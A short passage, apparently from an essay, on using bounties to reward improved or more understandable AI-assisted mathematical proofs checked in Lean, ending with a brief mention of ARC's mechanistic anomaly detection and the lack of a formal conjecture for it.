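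A bounty could instead reward improvements on the first proof. For the natural latents theorem, a sponsor could pay for each reduction in *C* and use Lean to check every claim, although readers have so far provided the reductions for free. A proof that people can understand may be worth more. The reader who had failed with Claude Fable promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant. In the essay on the future of mathematics, Hilton expects most mathematicians to regard machine proofs that nobody has worked to understand as "meaningless trophies". But Lean can't check whether an explanation is good, so a bounty for a clear proof would again depend on someone's judgment.

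Mechanistic anomaly detection, the approach ARC took up after its 2022 contest, is meant to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Winer wrote in June 2026 that nobody had managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Someone could offer a bounty for one, but would have to decide whether it captured the idea before asking an AI to prove it.
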